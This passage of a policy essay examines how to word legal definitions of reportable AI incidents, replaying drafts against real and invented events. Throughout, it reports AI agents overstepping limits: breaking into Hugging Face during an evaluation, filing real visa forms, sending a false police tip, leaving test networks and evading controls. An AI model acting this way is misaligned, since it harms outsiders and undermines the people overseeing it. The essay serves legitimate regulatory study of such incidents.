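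British financial firms have a similar duty under Principle 11 of the Financial Conduct Authority's rules, which requires them to disclose anything "of which that regulator would reasonably expect notice". In 2010 the authority's predecessor fined Goldman Sachs's London business £17.5 million, partly for not telling it that American regulators were investigating the bank and one of its London staff. The regulator accepted that the firm had not set out to hide the investigation. The case shows that a regulator can enforce such a duty, at least when the undisclosed fact is obviously important.

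Under the catch-all, OpenAI would have had to report the breach once it knew its own agents had attacked another company, without waiting to learn whether the agents had deceived anyone. The catch-all would still not cover the theft of an AI company's payroll records.

The last part of the clause also provides the comparison that SB 53 lacks. A developer that had told the authority there was a 20% chance of such an attack could not say afterwards that the attack merely confirmed a known risk, because something it had reported only as possible would have happened.

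### Reports that bury the serious cases

*From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, notes that principles can lead companies to do too much or too little, depending on their attitude to risk. If developers are unsure what the general standard covers, a cautious one might send hundreds of trivial notices and a bolder one might send none.

Banks show how far over-reporting can go. American banks must report transactions they suspect involve crime. They risk large penalties for missing one, while the law protects them from being sued over a report they file. In the 2023 fiscal year, the Treasury's financial crimes unit received about 4.6 million such reports. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 institutions that had filed more than 640,000 in 2017. At the median bank, about 4% led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. The institute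 wants lighter duties for its members, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, so the share of useful reports is probably higher than 4%.

The economist Előd Takáts explained the problem in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2007). As fines for missing a crime rise, banks report transactions that are less and less suspicious. If a bank reported every transaction, investigators couldn't use its reports to decide which transactions to examine. Takáts found American data consistent with this, and suggested lower fines and even a fee for each report.

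The effect of the fine is easy to calculate. A developer that considers only money will report a doubtful event if

q > C / F

where C is the cost of the report, F is the penalty for missing it, and q is the chance of having to pay that penalty if the developer stays silent. Suppose a short notice costs $2,000. With a $10 million penalty, the developer reports anything with more than one chance in 5,000 of leading to the penalty. With a $100,000 penalty, it reports only above one chance in 50.

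The workload also depends on how many companies are covered. If 15 frontier developers each sent 200 doubtful notices a year, and each took an official half an hour to sort, the work would take 1,500 hours, a little less than one person's working year. California could spare the staff time to avoid missing another breach like the Hugging Face one. The EU's rule for high-risk systems could eventually cover thousands of providers, so a catch-all there should apply only to the largest, or let providers list doubtful events in a quarterly summary. Charging a fee for each report would be a mistake in either place, because it would give developers another reason not to report.

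### Fair notice and milder penalties

One objection to general tax rules is that people should be able to know in advance what the law will punish them for. *Does the Use of General Anti-Avoidance Rules to Combat Tax Avoidance Breach …* sets out this objection but adds that some uncertainty is unavoidable, because even the most specific rules have borderline cases. The objection is strongest when an authority punishes a company based on a reading of the rule that nobody had heard before.

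A drafter can answer much of this objection by making the penalty depend on how clear the duty was. For a first, honest misjudgement under the catch-all, the authority might only order a late report. If the developer ignored published guidance, the authority could impose a penalty of up to $100,000. The full penalty should apply if the developer's own staff had concluded that the event was reportable, or if the developer used an arrangement covered by the anti-avoidance clause without disclosing it. Without the full penalty, a developer facing a $2 million reporting cost would save money by staying silent and paying the $100,000. Criminal penalties should be limited to concealment and false statements.

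Developers also need a way to get an answer before the deadline. The authority could run a confidential enquiry service, promise a reply within two working days, and pause the reporting deadline until it replies. An independent panel, like the British one, could publish anonymised opinions on difficult cases. If California, New York and Illinois shared the panel, they would be less likely to interpret the same words differently.

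Guidance can include safe harbours, which describe events that a developer never has to report under the catch-all. One might cover a wrong answer that a model gives in an internal test, with no effect outside the test environment and no attempt to evade monitoring. Safe harbours reduce both uncertainty and trivial reports, but they are precise rules, so developers can design their conduct to fit them. The anti-avoidance clause should therefore apply to safe harbours too, and the authority should be able to withdraw one for future events as soon as it sees developers exploiting it this way.

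## Redrafting a definition and testing it

Clauses that work well separately can fail once a drafter combines them, because an exception may cancel a trigger, or a repair to one element may open a gap in another. The drafter should therefore test the whole definition before it becomes law. One way to do so has seven steps:

1. Write down what the authority needs to learn.
2. Draft each element: event, time window, severity threshold, attribution rule, exceptions and notice.
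3. Give the draft to a hostile reader, a lawyer or engineer whose job is to find the cheapest way to avoid a report.
4. Replay past events against the draft.
5. Count the events it misses and the needless reports it requires.
6. Revise the draft and repeat the test until only expensive ways out remain.
7. Set a date for reviewing the definition.

The answer to step 1 affects all the later steps. Wei and Heim distinguish between learning from incidents and holding companies accountable for them. They note that few reporting systems do both, because the prospect of a fine discourages candid reports. In the example below, the authority's goal is to learn, and it fines a developer only for failing to report. It wants to find out within days when a frontier developer's AI system has contributed to serious harm, has acted outside its task in a way that could affect outsiders, or may have been stolen.

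### A first draft and the ways out of it

> A frontier developer must report within 15 days of discovering that one of its frontier models has
>
> (a) caused a death, a serious injury or more than $1 million of property damage within 24 hours of running;
>
> (b) broken into another organisation's computer system; or
>
> (c) had its weights stolen.
>
> This duty does not apply to evaluations designed to elicit dangerous behaviour.

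A hostile reader would soon find ways around this definition, even though it looks stricter than SB 53's because it covers break-ins and thefts of weights even when no one is injured. The reader should roughly estimate how much effort each workaround takes, because a developer will probably try the easiest first. Using the exception is easiest, since it takes only one sentence in every test plan. Adding a human approver takes more effort, and moving risky work to a contractor takes more still. All of these methods are hypothetical.

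| Words in the first draft | What a developer could do | Revised wording |
|---|---|---|
| "discovering" | Let a review board decide every three months what it has discovered | The clock starts when an alert or allegation reaches any employee, contractor or computer system |
| "evaluations designed to elicit dangerous behaviour" | Call all its work an evaluation | No exception once the system acts outside the test environment |
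| "one of its frontier models" | Use a slightly smaller model for risky work | Any AI system that the developer trains, tests or operates |
| "caused" | Have a person approve each action, then blame that person | "contributes to", even if a person's mistake was also necessary |
| "property damage" | Leave out lost income and count each customer's loss separately | "losses of any kind", counting related events together |
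| "within 24 hours of running" | Schedule risky steps to run two days later | 12 months, or as long as anything the system left behind can operate |
| "broken into" | Say that the other organisation had left its system open | Any significant action beyond the system's task |
| "stolen" | Keep no record of downloads, so that nobody can prove a theft | Access to the weights without permission |

The hostile reader should then look for loopholes in the revised wording. If an exception covers whatever happens inside the test environment, a developer could define that environment as the whole internet. If the rule covers actions beyond the system's task, the developer could instruct every agent to "use any means available", so that no action would be beyond its task. The final text has to close both loopholes.

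### Replaying real events

The first draft would have missed the Hugging Face breach. Its exception covers evaluations designed to elicit dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI had designed the evaluation to elicit hacking.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two more events to test the draft against. In one, Anthropic told one of its models to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it instead. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. The first draft would not cover this event, because the model did not break into any system or do any damage.

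In July, another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The first draft would miss this event too. A broader list of events would cover it, but a three-day deadline would still not have started until Anthropic noticed the tip. If the rule had required Anthropic to search July's logs by 31 August, and the search had found the tip, the notice would have been due by 3 September.

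### The revised definition

> A frontier developer must report any event in which: (a) one of its AI systems contributes to a death, an injury treated in hospital, or losses of any kind above $1 million, counting related events together; (b) one of its AI systems, while the developer or a contractor is running it, takes a significant action outside the test environment and beyond its task; or (c) someone gains access to the weights of one of its AI systems without permission. Its AI systems are those it trains, tests or operates. A system contributes to harm if its output or action formed part of the events that led to the harm, even if a person's decision, mistake or crime was also necessary. The system must have acted in the 12 months before the harm began, or have left something behind that could still operate. An action is significant if it gets past a security control, copies or changes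 an outsider's data, spends money, or sends an outsider a message or form. The test environment includes only equipment that the developer owns or has permission to use. An instruction to use any available means does not make an action against an outsider part of the task. A short notice is due three days after an alert or allegation reaches any employee, contractor or computer system working for the developer, or three days after the due date of a monthly log search that would have revealed the event. A full report is due within 30 days. The developer may leave out an allegation if its records are complete and show no related output or action.

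A legislature could add the anti-avoidance clause and the catch-all as backups to this precise text, but the drafter should test it without them because they would hide its weaknesses.

We can now test both drafts against the same ten invented scenarios. In scoring them, we assume that the developer would rather not report and will use any defensible argument to avoid it.

| Invented scenario | Does the authority need to know? | First draft | Revised draft |
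|---|---|---|---|
| During a hacking test, an agent leaves the test network and copies a university's private files | Yes | Missed | Reported |
| An agent deletes a hospital's surgery list, and a patient dies two days later | Yes | Missed | Reported |
| A doctor follows a chatbot's advice on a dose, and the patient goes to hospital | Yes | Missed | Reported |
| One fault in a payments agent costs 30 firms $50,000 each | Yes | Missed | Reported |
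| A model that a contractor is testing creates fake accounts on a real software forum | Yes | Missed | Reported |
| An intruder gets into the server that holds a model's weights, and nobody knows whether he copied them | Yes | Missed | Reported |
| A customer tells an agent to compare prices, and it breaks into a rival shop's server | Yes | Reported | Missed |
| An agent in a closed test tries to reach the internet, and a firewall stops it | No | Not reported | Not reported |
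| A factory's agent correctly stops a machine, and a worker trips on the way to restart it and breaks a wrist | No | Not reported | Needless report |
| A bank hires a security firm to test its defences, and the firm's agent breaks in as agreed | No | Needless report | Not reported |

The first draft misses six of the seven events the authority needs to know about, and the revised draft misses one. Each draft also produces one needless report.

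The first draft covered the break-in at the rival shop, but the revision does not, so it opened a gap while closing others. Paragraph (b) covers only systems that the developer or a contractor is running, because customers' agents probably send thousands of unrequested emails that no authority wants reported. The drafter can close the gap by adding to (b) any case in which an AI system, whoever is running it, breaks into an outsider's computer system without being told to. The security firm's agent would still be exempt. After every revision, the drafter should rerun all the scenarios, including those that the earlier text handled correctly.

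These scores overstate how well the revised draft works, because most of the scenarios are based on the weaknesses that the revision was meant to fix. Gomez and colleagues had a similar problem when they designed, applied and judged their own criteria. A fairer test would use scenarios written by people who have not seen the revision, such as hospital staff, security researchers and a developer's own engineers.

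A simple count also gives every scenario equal weight, however often it happens. If accidents like the broken wrist happen 200 times a year, they will produce 200 short notices, or about 400 hours of work at two hours each. Requiring a "material" contribution would exclude these accidents, but it might also exclude the chatbot's advice to the doctor, so accepting the 200 notices seems better.

### A change that costs too many reports

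The revised draft does not cover an agent that gets past every safeguard and fails only by luck, for example because the website it was attacking was down. The obvious fix is to add "or attempts to" to paragraph (b).

Suppose one developer's agents attempt 50,000 forbidden actions a year. The controls stop 49,970 of them. Of the other 30, 10 affect an outsider and 20 fail by chance. The draft already covers the 10. Extending the definition to attempts would add the 20 near misses, but also the 49,970 attempts that the controls stopped as intended. At two hours per report, reporting them all would take about 100,000 hours a year, the work of more than 50 people at a single company.

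The drafter could instead require a report when an action "gets past every control meant to stop it and fails for another reason". That would add 20 reports and 40 hours. A quarterly total of the attempts that the controls did stop would be enough to show whether such attempts were becoming more common. The developer might later claim that some remaining control had been meant to stop the agent, so the rule should count only controls that the developer listed before the agent started work.

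*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends mandatory reporting of near misses. The recommendation is sound if near misses are defined narrowly. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, defines a near miss as an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of an incident. Almost any blocked attempt could meet that description. Such a broad definition does little harm in voluntary guidance, but a developer facing penalties might report everything.

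Wei and Heim suggest that a voluntary reporting system could cover such events alongside the mandatory one. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers. An AI authority could likewise require reports of serious events and invite engineers to report anything else that worries them, with a promise of confidentiality.

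### OpenAI's wording

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's proposal would cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and "compromise the third party's ...".

This would have covered the Hugging Face breach, and the monitoring duty would make it harder for a developer to avoid learning about incidents. The word "could" also allows reporting before anyone has confirmed the damage. But OpenAI joined its two conditions with "and", so an incident has to meet both. If an agent got into a hospital's server and shut it down without reading anything, the developer could say no confidential information was at risk. The visa applications and the police tip would probably fail both conditions, because the model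 used public forms. An agent that got past its own developer's controls would not be covered until it posed a threat to somebody else.

Replacing "and" with "or" would cover the hospital server but not the false tip, which would need something like paragraph (b). OpenAI set out its wording in a LinkedIn post and so may not have meant it as finished legal text. Still, a legislature that copied the wording would be tailoring its rule to the last incident, as the British government did when it extended its charge on wages to the previous form of bonus.

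### Reporting what the authority would learn from

Arnold and Llerena propose basing reporting on which information is most likely to change how the government or the public understands AI risks. They suggest including unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but other events could require one too. They would also include model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed.

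Under this test, the authority would hear about the Hugging Face breach and probably about the visa applications. But a developer could easily avoid reporting an event by saying that it expected it. The developer also cannot judge what the government would learn, because it does not see other developers' reports. An event that looks routine at one company could be the fifth of its kind that month.

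The idea works better as a guide for whoever writes the list of reportable events than as a test for developers to apply. Arnold and Llerena accept that the authority may no longer need reports of some kinds of event once it understands them. The authority should decide when that is so, because developers would tend to declare a problem understood too early.

Their advice on the burden of reporting is easier to adopt directly. They would accept a broad definition where the report is short, and keep narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. They also think events like the Hugging Face breach may not need rapid reporting. The revised draft follows this advice only in part, since it requires a brief notice within three days. The notice seems worth the small effort, because on the third day nobody may know whether the agents are still attacking someone.

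### The federal definition of a control incident

Guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term. It defines a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. The definition covers development, evaluation and use, and does not require any effect outside the company.

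Hoefer thinks the visa applications closely resemble such an incident, and the false police tip would also fit the definition if nobody had told the model to send it. The policies can be "explicit or implicit", so a developer could not avoid the definition by leaving them unwritten.

The main weakness is the word "uninstructed". The guidance treats an action as instructed if it results from an adversarial prompt injection, meaning text that an outsider plants to mislead the agent. A developer could search the web pages its agent had read, find a suspicious sentence and blame it for the whole event. The distinction is useful for diagnosis, because a tricked agent needs a different repair from one that went wrong by itself. A reporting rule should cover both kinds of event and let the developer give its explanation in the report.

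The guidance also leaves severity scores to future work, so each company has to decide what "significant" means. In October the White House's AI task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a Defense Department official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the reporting process. If he makes the guidance mandatory, "significant" will need a definition.

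The table applies the proposals to the three real events and two invented ones.

| Event | OpenAI's wording | Arnold and Llerena's test | Federal control incident | Revised draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Visa applications | Not covered | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |
| False police tip | Not covered | Probably covered | Probably covered | Covered |
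| Theft of weights by a person, with no injury (invented) | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Patient harmed by a chatbot's advice (invented) | Not covered | Only if it teaches something new | Not covered | Covered |

The comparison is a little unfair to the first and third proposals, because OpenAI wanted an addition to SB 53 and the federal agencies treat theft by a person as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. But a state that adopted either text as its only definition would have these gaps.

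Even the revised draft covers only frontier developers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point to University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads by itself between devices. If a criminal released such a worm, no developer might have any record of it. The authority would have to learn about it from the victims, which is why Matias and Zhang call for independent incident reporting.

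### The Carnegie report and the bills in Congress

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, advises California on implementing SB 53. It treats the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy, and it lists how the state sorts incident information among the early choices that will shape how it manages those risks. It also says that California will need to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. SB 53's definition did badly by that standard in July, when the most informative event under the law so far led to no mandatory report.

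The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, combines incident reporting with transparency requirements, independent audits and emergency powers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The version described there would also override state law in three areas. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place, and that neither it nor its two main rivals has become law.

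Whether a federal definition overrides state law or only sets a minimum could matter more for incident reporting than its exact wording. A misplaced "and" in a definition that overrides state law creates a gap in every state, but if the definition only sets a minimum, California could still require reports of the events it misses.

A federal rule could also replace California's without any action by Congress. SB 53, as published by the legal database Counsel Stack, allows the state's emergency services office to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" its own. A developer can then comply by following the federal document, even if that document doesn't require any report to California. Before designating one, the office should apply both definitions to past events, because two definitions that look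 equivalent can differ on half the cases.

### What California's executive order changed

In State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, Governor Newsom told the state's Government Operations Agency to send him recommendations by 16 November. One topic was whether to update the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", covering those that large frontier developers had recently reported. The order did not change the definition itself, because a governor cannot amend a law by order.

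The agency's recommendations came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises them as expanding incident reporting, setting state safety standards, requiring independent testing and giving the state power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. As of December 2026, SB 53's definition has therefore not changed since the day of the breach.

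The order's wording would be a poor basis for the new definition, because a list of "loss-of-control incidents" would still depend on a term that SB 53 leaves undefined. A developer that took the view of OpenAI's witness at the August hearing could argue that the model that filed visa applications was under control because it was still pursuing its assigned task. The recently reported incidents are useful for testing a draft, but a definition that only describes them will miss new kinds of incidents.

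The order may help more with checking. It gave the state until 1 May 2027 to publish criteria for independent verification organisations, which will assess AI models for safety. It also set a deadline of 1 December 2027 for a related step under the state's new law on AI auditors. If the Legislature gave such bodies access to developers' logs, they could check a sample of the events that each developer decided not to report.

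### Who should be able to change the definition

If the Legislature passes an ordinary bill by September 2027, the new definition will normally take effect on 1 January 2028, more than 17 months after the Hugging Face breach. Frontier developers release several generations of models in that time. An urgent bill could take effect at once but would need a two-thirds majority in both houses.

California considered a faster way to update a different definition, that of "large developer". An early version of SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General update it by regulation, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In a later version, the Department of Technology could only advise the Legislature. When Governor Newsom signed the law, he presented the department's yearly recommendations as the way to keep the law up to date (Governor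 of California, 2025), but they need not cover the incident definition.

Arnold and Llerena argue for narrow rulemaking power, which would let an agency refine the reporting rules without a new law. They expect the right scope of reporting to change as governments learn which abilities and uses matter most. But agencies can be slow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points to a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. Rulemaking power therefore needs a deadline, and a working definition should apply until the agency finishes.

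Regulators also have reasons to leave the definition alone. Companies build monitoring software and train staff around it, and each change costs them money and makes it harder to compare one year's reports with the next. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for relying on disclosure and incident reporting, which leave room for experimentation, and for building rules around demonstrated risks. This is a good argument against detailed technical requirements but a weaker one for a narrow incident definition, because the foundation also expects the reports to give policymakers the information they need to improve the law, and a definition that produces no reports cannot provide it.

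Rulemaking power could also work against the public. A future administration could quietly narrow the definition, and companies with large legal departments would take part in every round of drafting. According to The Next Web, OpenAI opposed the bill that preceded SB 53 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it. Less than a year later, it proposed its own amendment. Its support for a stronger law may well be sincere, but a company that proposes a definition has an interest in what that definition covers.

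Experts also move between government and AI companies. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, Michael Chen has since joined California's emergency services office, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, and an authority needs people who understand the technology. But because of them, the authority should not rely on a private conversation among specialists to settle the wording.

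A sensible compromise would make the definition easier to widen in an emergency than to narrow.

| Change | Who decides | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| The law's purpose, the companies it covers and the maximum penalty | Legislature | At the speed of an ordinary bill |
| Adding a kind of event after an unforeseen incident | Authority | Within 30 days, for up to a year, with public comment during that time |
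| Changing a number, such as a dollar limit or a time window | Authority, within limits set by the Legislature | Once a year, after public comment |
| Removing a kind of event or adding an exception | Authority, unless the Legislature objects | At least six months after publishing the proposal |

Under this arrangement, California could have made breaches like the Hugging Face one reportable by late August 2026, although the change would not have covered that breach itself. The definition might still grow every year, because officials get more blame for missing an event than for collecting useless reports. An emergency addition should therefore expire after a year unless the authority can show how many reports the addition produced and what officials did with them.

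The replay test can also make lobbyists account for the effects of the wording they propose. Anyone who proposes new wording, including the authority, should have to publish a list of the known past events it would add or remove. Under this rule, carmakers who asked for a five-second window would have had to count the crashes it excluded. OpenAI would have had to explain in August why an agent that shuts down a hospital's server without reading its files should not count as an incident.

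The first review should come 12 months after the definition takes effect, with later ones every two years. A review should come sooner if a serious incident turns out not to be reportable, a court ruling changes the meaning of a term, or a full year passes without a report. At each review, the authority should give the text to a new hostile reader, because the previous one will have stopped noticing familiar gaps.
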